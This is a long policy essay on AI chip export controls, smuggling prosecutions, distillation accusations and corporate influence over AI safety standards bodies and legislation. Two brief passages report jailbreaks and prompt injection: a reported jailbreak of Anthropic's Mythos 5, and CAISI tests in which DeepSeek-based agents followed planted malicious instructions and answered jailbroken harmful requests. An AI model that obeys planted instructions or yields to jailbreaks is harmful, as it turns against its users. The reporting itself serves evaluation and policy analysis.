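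The November rule has a competitive effect too. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company and Amazon each want to build a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. The Malaysian company's supplier needs a licence, while Amazon's only has to file reports. The government can more easily investigate an American owner, so the distinction isn't arbitrary. But one of the largest smuggling prosecutions is against a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro.

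Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips to China, but its argument deserves an answer. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, argued that China would get its chips from somebody and that Huawei was ready to supply them. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". On this view, selling chips to China makes it dependent on American technology and takes revenue away from Huawei.

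When Washington allowed the sales, China's government restricted them. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. Each company was thought to have American permission to buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had still sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips to China in the latest quarter, but Beijing clearly didn't intend to become dependent on them. This weakens Huang's argument. His defenders can answer that Beijing became so determined only because of the 2022 controls, and we can't test whether they're right.

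The US government has openly mixed safety and competitive reasons. When the November rule came out, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said it would keep chips from "ill-intentioned hands" and help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Ten months earlier, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, had defended the H200 sales, saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

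The 25% duty is especially hard to explain on security grounds, because paying it doesn't make an H200 any less useful to the Chinese army. It makes more sense as a term of a trade deal. But Nvidia doesn't seem to have simply captured the regulators, since it lost in April 2025, won in July and again in January 2026, and then lost when the government restricted remote access.

### Were Anthropic's smuggling claims tall tales?

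In an April 2025 post, Anthropic said that China had "sophisticated smuggling operations" involving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips, and that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that an Nvidia spokesperson mocked the idea that anyone could smuggle "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" this way and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security was bigger than any company's interest.

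Both anecdotes came from real cases, which TechSpot describes, so Nvidia was wrong to treat them as inventions. In 2023 Hong Kong customs officers arrested two people for trying to smuggle 70 high-end graphics cards with 617 pounds of lobsters. The woman with the false belly was carrying 202 Intel processors, which were not AI chips, and Nvidia was right that people don't hide racks of AI servers under their clothes. Anthropic accurately wrote "processors" but put the story in a paragraph about AI chips, where most readers would take it as evidence of AI chip smuggling.

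Prosecutors have since described much larger operations, which relied on false paperwork. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Gerut describes other cases. In Florida, prosecutors say two men set up a fake property company and shipped 400 A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Three other men allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million by pretending the buyers were in Thailand, but a supplier's checks stopped the sale. When one of them drafted a pitch to customers, another allegedly replied, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." The case against Yih-Shyan Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder, concerns an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. He has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors haven't charged the company.

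US officials were already investigating one of Nvidia's customers, the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, when Nvidia made its "tall tales" remark in May 2025. Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, report that the investigation began in 2024 and that officials asked Nvidia that May for records of its sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. The investigation is now criminal, but the report mentions no charges. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, according to The National's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left last year as it launches internal investigation* (2026).

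Most of these cases are still allegations, but together with the guilty pleas they strongly support Anthropic's main claim. They also lend some support to its proposal to lower the diffusion rule's limit, which would have let a buyer in a middle-tier country obtain the equivalent of 1,700 H100s without a licence. The Florida shipments were well below that limit. A licence officer might have asked why a Tampa property company wanted the chips, although smugglers who forge documents can lie to the officer too.

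We can't work out from the prosecutions how much of China's computing power comes from smuggling, because they cover only the people who get caught. They also don't prove that stricter controls would reduce smuggling. Greg Thomas, whose company tracks grey-market chips, told Gerut that the controls had made chips so scarce that smuggling was almost irresistible, because "the money is just too good."

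### The case against Chinese models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best at a small fraction of the price. Two months later, in its proposals to the White House for national AI policy, OpenAI described DeepSeek as state-subsidised and state-controlled, and compared it with Huawei. OpenAI also proposed that the countries with the freest access to American technology ban Chinese equipment and models that violated users' privacy or created security risks.

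Some of this was reasonable, because a customer who uses DeepSeek's app sends data to a company that has to obey Chinese law. But R1 is an open-weight model. A hospital that downloads it and runs it on its own computers sends DeepSeek nothing, so the privacy argument doesn't apply. A downloaded model could still have hidden faults. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, reported in November 2025 that R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. Its researchers thought this was probably an accident of training. The finding is a reason to test the model before using it for anything important, and US government testers have compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. A ban across allied countries would go much further than testing, and it would remove OpenAI's cheapest competition.

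American companies also accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer might put a million difficult questions to Claude, collect the answers, and train its own model to imitate them. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. In February 2026 OpenAI told Moolenaar's committee that DeepSeek was still distilling its models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

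Anthropic has the account records, so it is in a good position to make these specific accusations, but outsiders can't inspect the records and have to take the company's word for who was behind the accounts. DeepSeek had earlier said, in material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although it had collected web pages that contained some. That doesn't answer Anthropic's accusations. The most reasonable conclusion is that large-scale distillation probably happened and that nobody outside the companies knows how much it helped.

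Anthropic then used the accusations to argue for chip controls. It said that distilling on this scale takes computing power, so restricting chips also limits distillation. This is true but not a very strong argument, because distillation appeals to developers as a way to get part of the way with less computing power. If Chinese companies can keep up by copying answers, chip controls will hold them back less than supporters of the controls hope. Identity checks, limits on suspicious accounts and lawsuits would deal with the conduct more directly. The safety argument is that a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. That is a real worry, but it applies to any capable model whose developer neglects safeguards, copied or not.

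In May 2026 Anthropic published a longer paper that called the export controls "incredibly successful". It attributed the strength of Chinese models to their developers' talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. One of its better pieces of evidence, reported by The Decoder, is an estimate that Huawei would supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But the overall argument is hard to disprove, because Anthropic could cite a lag in Chinese models as evidence that the controls work and the lack of one as evidence that they need to be tighter. The November rule offers a better test because it closes one of the main loopholes. If Anthropic is right, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen over the next year or two.

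### Surveillance in Xinjiang

The United States has also used export controls on explicitly ethical grounds. In October 2019 the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, which names buyers that need a licence for American goods. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, where China had detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The department said all 28 were implicated in repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance.

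There was good evidence of the abuses independent of the American government. Human Rights Watch had reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang and found that it flagged people for investigation over things as ordinary as using too much electricity. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that China's treatment of the Uyghurs might amount to crimes against humanity.

The department announced the listings three days before trade talks with China, which made people suspicious. The following year Trump said he had held off punishing Chinese officials over Xinjiang because he was in the middle of a trade deal. That suggests his government enforced its ethics when it was convenient, but it doesn't weaken the evidence about Xinjiang.

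The competitive effect also differed from what a protectionist would want. An Entity listing stops American companies from selling parts to a listed company, but doesn't stop that company from selling cameras in America. The listing first hurt American suppliers of chips and hard drives. It also threatened the growth of some of China's most promising AI companies, which might have pleased their foreign rivals. It's less clear that it helped anyone in Xinjiang, since Hikvision's revenue grew in each of the next two years and police forces could still buy Chinese equipment.

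### China's reply

In December 2022, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) against the US chip controls. It accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to cover protectionism and of disrupting global supply chains. The United States answered that the WTO was not the right place to settle questions of national security. China still held its position in 2026, when its embassy in Washington told Gerut that America was "overstretching the concept of national security" and violating the principles of fair competition.

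Some of the evidence supports China's view that the controls are protectionist. American politicians keep talking about winning a race, and selling exemptions for 25% of the price makes the government's security concerns look negotiable. But the chip controls are an odd kind of protectionism. A protectionist government usually keeps foreign goods out so that its own companies can sell more. These controls stop America's most valuable chip company from selling to one of its biggest markets, while protecting the American companies that buy chips and sell AI. Trade law has a test for disguised protectionism, but any such test is hard to apply to a technology with both military and commercial uses. A lead in AI is worth a great deal of money, and if AI decides who has the better weapons, it is also a matter of security.

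China makes security arguments of its own. In July 2025, just after the US agreed to allow H20 sales to China again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained tracking features or a "backdoor" that would let outsiders control it. Nvidia said it did not. The regulator's concern had some basis, since members of the US Congress had proposed requiring location tracking in exported chips. But the summons also encouraged Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, just as OpenAI's warning about DeepSeek would have encouraged companies in allied countries to buy from OpenAI. China has also cited national security when restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

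### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if the technology never leaves the country. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone. The suspension lasted several weeks. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the order as the first known American use of export control powers of this kind.

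The order gave no detailed reason. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, wrote that the order reportedly followed a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5, and the White House worried that China might use it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. It said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, that this had found only minor vulnerabilities, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

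This argument about marginal risk resembles Nvidia's argument about chips. Huang said China would get its computing power elsewhere, and Anthropic said attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Whether either argument is right depends on what the alternatives can do. Anthropic had checked and named a specific competing model, which was more than the government had offered publicly in reply. But Anthropic was also judging its own product, on the evening the product was recalled.

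The government's motives are also open to question. In late February the Pentagon had moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to drop its limits on military uses of Claude. The administration was already fighting Anthropic, so it may have been quicker to act than it would have been against a friendlier company. It may also have been alarmed by a model that Anthropic had described as unusually capable.

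The episode fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic's warnings were a route to advantage. Its own best products went offline while OpenAI's stayed on sale, the opposite of what it would have wanted if it had hoped to frighten officials into burdening its rivals. A company trying this strategy would risk officials believing its warnings and restricting it first.

It doesn't refute the theory, because plans can fail. The order also wasn't the kind of regulation Anthropic had asked for. In its statement, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Critics could call that convenient, but Anthropic said it had taken this position publicly before the order.

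Amodei kept asking for mandatory testing that summer and for federal regulation in November, after he had seen what the government could do to his company. If he had only been pretending to want oversight, he might have stopped. But the suspension also gave Anthropic a new commercial reason to want a law. Without one, an official could suspend its main product with a letter, and a statute with clear standards and a right of appeal would make that harder.

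## Who writes AI safety standards, and who gains from them?

Safety laws are often vague. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and an "acceptable" level of remaining risk, and leaves a standards body to work out what a company has to do. The people who fill in those details can decide which products pass, and many of them work for the companies that make the products.

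### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help run power grids. The European Commission explained how a technical standard comes to count as obeying the law in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

1. The law sets general requirements for things like accuracy, data quality and human oversight.
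2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations, to write the details. It did this in 2023 and sent a revised request in 2025.
3. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. National standards organisations comment and vote. There is also a public enquiry, in which people who don't belong to a national organisation can comment too, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).
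4. The Commission checks the finished text against the law. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
5. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means that the authorities treat it as having met the requirements the standard covers.

Companies don't have to use these "harmonised standards", but most will. A company that doesn't follow them has to show that its own approach is good enough. If it makes biometric systems, it must also get an outside body to assess them, while a maker that follows the standards may assess its own.

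The Commission can reject a finished draft but cannot write the technical content itself. The Ombudsman opened her inquiry in September 2025, and when the Commission replied to her, it had not yet cited any AI standards.

American states and cities often take a shorter route and simply write a private organisation's code into their own law.

### Where a participant can tilt the result

A company can gain more influence over a standard by sending more people to help write it. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, explains that a multinational can join the national standards organisation of every country where it has an office. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make much the same point in a meeting, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". A former representative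 of the European consumer organisation BEUC described something similar.

A working group often starts with no text and asks for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft. If the group accepts it, the company has little left to do to comply, while its competitors have to rewrite their procedures.

The AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, define risk differently. The Act defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm. The ISO standard deals with risk to the organisation, including risk to its profits. An expert who sat on both the European and international committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit. The Commission agreed that this definition did not fit the law.

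A standard's test methods can decide which models pass. Suppose a standard says that a loan model may wrongly refuse no more than 6% of creditworthy applicants. One bank's model wrongly refuses 4% of 9,000 creditworthy applicants from the majority and 20% of 1,000 from a minority. That makes 560 mistakes in 10,000, or 5.6%, so the model passes. If the standard applied the limit to each group separately, the model would fail. A vendor whose models do badly on small groups would therefore have a good reason to join the working group on testing.

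Finally, a participant whose products would fail a standard can gain from delaying it, though delay hurts small companies that need to know what to build. American companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, and the dispute delayed work on quality management for more than a year. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suspected that the delay was deliberate but offered no proof. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late.

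### Hydrolevel and the boiler code

The US Supreme Court has decided two cases in which companies used a safety code against a competitor. The first was about a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the American market for these cutoffs for decades. In the 1960s a small company called Hydrolevel began selling a version with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

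The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote the boiler code that 46 states had adopted. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company, and planned a letter asking the society whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. The society passed the letter to Hardin, who answered it without consulting the rest of the subcommittee. He wrote that with a time delay there would be "no positive assurance" that the water would not fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the answer to turn customers against Hydrolevel.

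When Hydrolevel complained, the subcommittee, which James now chaired, confirmed the answer. Hydrolevel sued, McDonnell & Miller and the insurer settled, and a jury awarded Hydrolevel $3.3 million against the society.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable by six votes to three. It ruled that a standards organisation is liable under antitrust law when people who appear to act with its authority use that authority to harm a competitor, even if the organisation never approved what they did and gained nothing from it. The majority thought this would give such organisations a reason to police their volunteers. Justice Powell, dissenting, objected to exposing a non-profit society to triple damages for acts it had not approved.

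The Court didn't decide whether time delays were dangerous. Even if they were, Hydrolevel's competitor should not have answered its own question on the society's behalf.

### Allied Tube and the plastic conduit

Electricians run wires through pipes called conduit, which for a long time were usually steel. A company called Indian Head made conduit from PVC, a plastic that was more flexible than steel and cheaper to install. In 1980 it asked the National Fire Protection Association to approve PVC conduit in the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law with few changes. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal went to a vote at the association's annual meeting.

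Steel producers argued that PVC was a safety risk because burning it might give off toxic fumes. They also agreed to recruit new members to vote against the proposal. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, signed up 155 of the 230 recruits, including a sales director's wife and employees who had nothing to do with electrical products. The group spent more than $100,000 on memberships and travel. At the meeting, its leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell people how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had got round its rules without breaking them.

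Indian Head sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million before the damages were tripled. The jury found that Allied Tube had subverted the process, but also that it had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that PVC was unsafe. Allied Tube used its safety argument strategically and broke the law, even though it was partly sincere.

In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that Allied Tube could not claim the antitrust immunity that protects people who lobby governments. The Court held that a company with a financial interest does not have this immunity when it helps decide a private association's standard and the standard itself harms a competitor in the market. Steel makers could vigorously present their evidence about fumes to the association, but they risked liability if they packed the vote. Justice White warned in his dissent that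 the ruling would discourage companies from taking part in standards work.

These cases give an injured company a remedy, but a slow one. Hydrolevel lost customers in 1971 and won at the Supreme Court in 1982. If an AI startup had to wait eleven years for a ruling, its model would be obsolete by then.

### Who sits on the European committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who else was at a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others whom posts or conference profiles clearly described as members. It found 143:

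| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the members. More than half the corporate members worked for European companies, though most of these sent only one person.

The Commission put the membership at more than 200, so the search missed many people. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect the omissions to be biased, but a consultant looking for clients has more reason to advertise committee work on LinkedIn than a civil servant does. The membership lists that some national organisations publish are better evidence. Industry supplied 30 of the Dutch AI committee's 52 members and more than half of the British committee's 89. Two of the British members came from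 civil society.

The Commission did not deny that industry had a majority. It called this "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical", and said that civil society was much better represented than in other areas of safety regulation. The reply is partly fair, because people who have tested large AI systems mostly work for companies that sell them, and a committee without them might write tests that nobody could run. But engineers' expertise is in measuring how often a loan model makes mistakes, which gives them no special authority on the political question of how many mistakes a minority should have to put up with.

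A majority also doesn't always get its way. In the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it wherever European law required. The few civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were making a difference in the working groups. But they can't vote on the final text, which is left to national delegations, and Microsoft employees regularly led at least three of those.

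### The international committee and rivalry between states

Many European standards start as international ones. In AI, these come from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a committee of two worldwide standards organisations. By agreement, CEN and CENELEC give priority to international standards that meet European needs. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was working on closely resembled international ones. A company that edits the international text therefore gets a head start in Europe.

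When Corporate Europe Observatory examined SC 42, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. An American organisation runs its secretariat. OpenAI also takes part, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Countries vote through their national standards organisations, so governments as well as companies have a reason to care who participates.

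When the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, it unintentionally gave the company more influence over technical standards. American engineers, unsure what they could legally say in front of Huawei's, began to withdraw from standards meetings. In June 2020 the Commerce Department changed the rule so that they could go back. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The European Commission reportedly left ETSI, a European standards organisation, out of its request for AI standards because it thought American and Chinese companies had too much influence there.

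Evidence from Xinjiang shows that the ethical concern about surveillance is real. But a country also gains if the world adopts standards that its own companies already meet, and officials rarely say whether ethics or advantage motivates them.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a broader job. It tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, usually under voluntary agreements with American developers. It also assesses foreign models, opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and works to secure American dominance of international AI standards. Its assessments of foreign models may be honest, but because it also promotes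 their American competitors' interests, readers have reason to want to see the test results.

CAISI published such results at the end of September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. It downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own servers, so the results did not depend on DeepSeek's app.

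The best American model did better than DeepSeek's on almost every benchmark, and it solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Researchers also planted malicious instructions, such as an order to send phishing emails, in material that AI agents had to read. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents based on the American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

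Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Critics thought this went well beyond the evidence. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, pointed out that the evaluation had found no backdoor or malicious code, and argued that it presented ordinary weaknesses as a foreign threat. Poor resistance to jailbreaks is a reason to put filters around a model, whichever country it comes from. The cost comparison is also of little relevance to a hospital that runs DeepSeek on its own computers. CAISI counted Chinese propaganda without running a similar test for American propaganda.

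The security findings are still worth taking seriously. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone who doubts the scores can download them and repeat the tests. CAISI's later evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was less one-sided than Lutnick's remarks. CAISI called the model the most capable from China at the time, though behind the leading American models, and found it heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English.

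CAISI also treats the two groups of companies differently, which is a less obvious problem. OpenAI says that testing by the American and British government institutes led to "concrete improvements" in its systems. A developer that works with CAISI before release can fix a fault before customers hear of it, while DeepSeek's faults came out in a press release. DeepSeek might have declined an invitation to cooperate, but customers comparing the companies should consider this difference.

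CAISI is also exposed to politics. Kahn reported in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) that the administration replaced its first choice for director because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months.

### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) would make CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety, within a national framework based on state laws such as SB 53. CAISI would evaluate models and make recommendations, but would not approve or block releases, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Private assessors would do much of the checking. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* questioned their role because, with only about five frontier developers to assess, a government team might be faster and more independent.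 It also warned that the force of the requirements would depend on CAISI having enough staff and equipment to apply them.

OpenAI has a say in both the standards it would have to meet and how those private assessors check compliance. It helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for the assessors. It also helped found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and has a seat on the steering committee of a coalition that sets standards for labelling AI-made media. None of this is improper, and a company that stayed away would be criticised for it.

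In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory rules for "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, and none for startups or researchers far behind it. He added that the rules should not entrench incumbents or become a way to restrict open-weight models. In March 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had proposed to the White House that allied countries ban certain Chinese models. In May 2026, Lehane had even suggested a global body, perhaps like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that China could join (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026).

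Sam Altman's version in July had a more commercial side. He proposed an American-led forum that would set standards and make the technology "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Offering access could persuade countries to adopt good safety rules, but it would also tie them to American suppliers, and OpenAI is one of the largest.

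### The Hassabis plan and the labs' own standards body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a more detailed proposal in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based the proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source AI. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities and signs of deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

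The new body would define "frontier" by scores on regularly updated benchmarks, which avoids the main problem with a fixed computing threshold. The rules could also cover foreign and open-weight models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came out the same month, nearly matched the best American ones. A body that American companies funded might therefore have decided whether their new competitor could enter their home market. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* noted that China had called for an organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States.

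Hassabis acknowledged that the frontier companies would help develop the first tests, although he wanted the body to write its own secret tests later. The companies' involvement affects which dangers get attention. His list includes cyberattacks, biological threats and deception, but not the military use of AI. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of existential risk was again crowding out dangers that already exist, such as AI systems used to kill people in war.

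The plan won support from Microsoft's chief executive and qualified praise from Altman and Elon Musk. Even David Sacks saw merit in it and preferred it to direct government regulation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted a clear timetable for making the tests compulsory, with independent audits. FINRA's own record is less encouraging. Kahn reports that a former head of enforcement thought its fines were so low that some large brokerages would rather pay them occasionally than comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", it labelled none, though one consultancy counted at least 13 that deserved the label.

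The next proposal was weaker than the Hassabis plan. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) described reports that the three would go ahead without government oversight, because a White House order to provide it lacked enough support inside the administration. They hoped to start by early 2027. 信報財經新聞, the Hong Kong Economic Journal, reported that the authority's standards would be voluntary, and that it would decide which models counted as frontier and what qualifications auditors needed. The companies had not decided who could join.

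The labs had asked for oversight, so it would be unfair to blame only them for its absence. But without it, three competitors would write the tests, choose who takes them and approve the examiners. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called this a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he compared it to the American credit-rating system. In 1975 regulators gave three rating firms official status without publishing criteria for other firms to qualify, and those three later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez sells AI to banks and defence ministries, so he has an obvious interest in keeping his larger rivals from setting the terms. His example is still a good one, because the ratings became so important only after regulators built them into their own rules.

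Cohere might be exempt from the new standards because its models are behind the frontier, but the exemption may not help it much. A cautious bank could start asking every supplier for the authority's approval, just as websites kept Google's tools after the GDPR. Cohere would then have to meet a voluntary standard or lose the sale. If the authority refused to assess Cohere's models, or used tests that favoured the authority's founders, Cohere could cite *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube* in court.

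## Do AI companies lobby for rules that burden rivals or for fewer rules?

AI companies have done both, but they have tried to weaken or block rules far more often than to burden rivals with them. They also tend to sound more supportive of regulation in speeches and essays than in response to specific bills.

### OpenAI's call for licences

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety rules. People who think AI companies want regulation to shut out competitors often cite this, and licensing is a well-known way to protect incumbents. But Altman also said that the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source developers. A week later, OpenAI wrote that models below a high threshold should need neither licences nor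 audits.

In Europe, OpenAI had been asking for lighter rules. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that the company had sent EU officials a paper the year before. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, one of its early language models, was not a high-risk system in itself and so should not automatically face the strictest duties in the planned AI Act. The two positions are compatible, since a company can believe that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that a much stronger model should need a licence. But the licences would mostly have applied to future models, while the European duties threatened products already on sale.

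Other companies lobbied Brussels in the same direction. *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules, reports that Google's DeepMind also opposed "high-risk" status for general-purpose models. Google wanted the duties to fall instead on the companies that put a model to use, which would have burdened its customers more than its rivals. Meta also opposed strict obligations for general-purpose models. The institute found no public information about lobbying by Anthropic, which doesn't prove there was none.

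By 2025 OpenAI had changed its position in Washington as well. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compares the largest companies' replies to the Trump administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. OpenAI's reply proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state AI laws. In May, two years after asking the Senate to require licences for AI, Altman told it that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

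This reversal fits poorly with the theory that he wanted licences to keep out competitors. OpenAI had more reason to want a barrier in 2025, when DeepSeek was undercutting its prices, than in 2023, when it was well ahead. A simpler explanation is that licences were popular in 2023 and unpopular under Trump. OpenAI still asked for one rule that would have hurt a rival, the ban on certain Chinese models in allied countries.

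### Which companies the laws reach

California's SB 1047 was the first serious American attempt to regulate frontier models. It would have required developers to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut their models down, and it would have made them liable if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, although his company xAI would probably have had to comply.

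Anthropic took a middle position. It asked legislators for changes to the bill, including removing the state's power to punish a developer before any harm had occurred. After they made many of these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Yew and Judge quote a less enthusiastic passage from Anthropic's response, in which the company called the "nascency" of AI testing "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

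The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the bills that followed in California, New York and Michigan, and found that state legislators had turned away from liability and towards transparency. Anthropic backed SB 53, California's second attempt. OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a hostile but detailed list of company positions posted on the forum LessWrong, counts this as opposition. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction, but only after it had passed the legislature.

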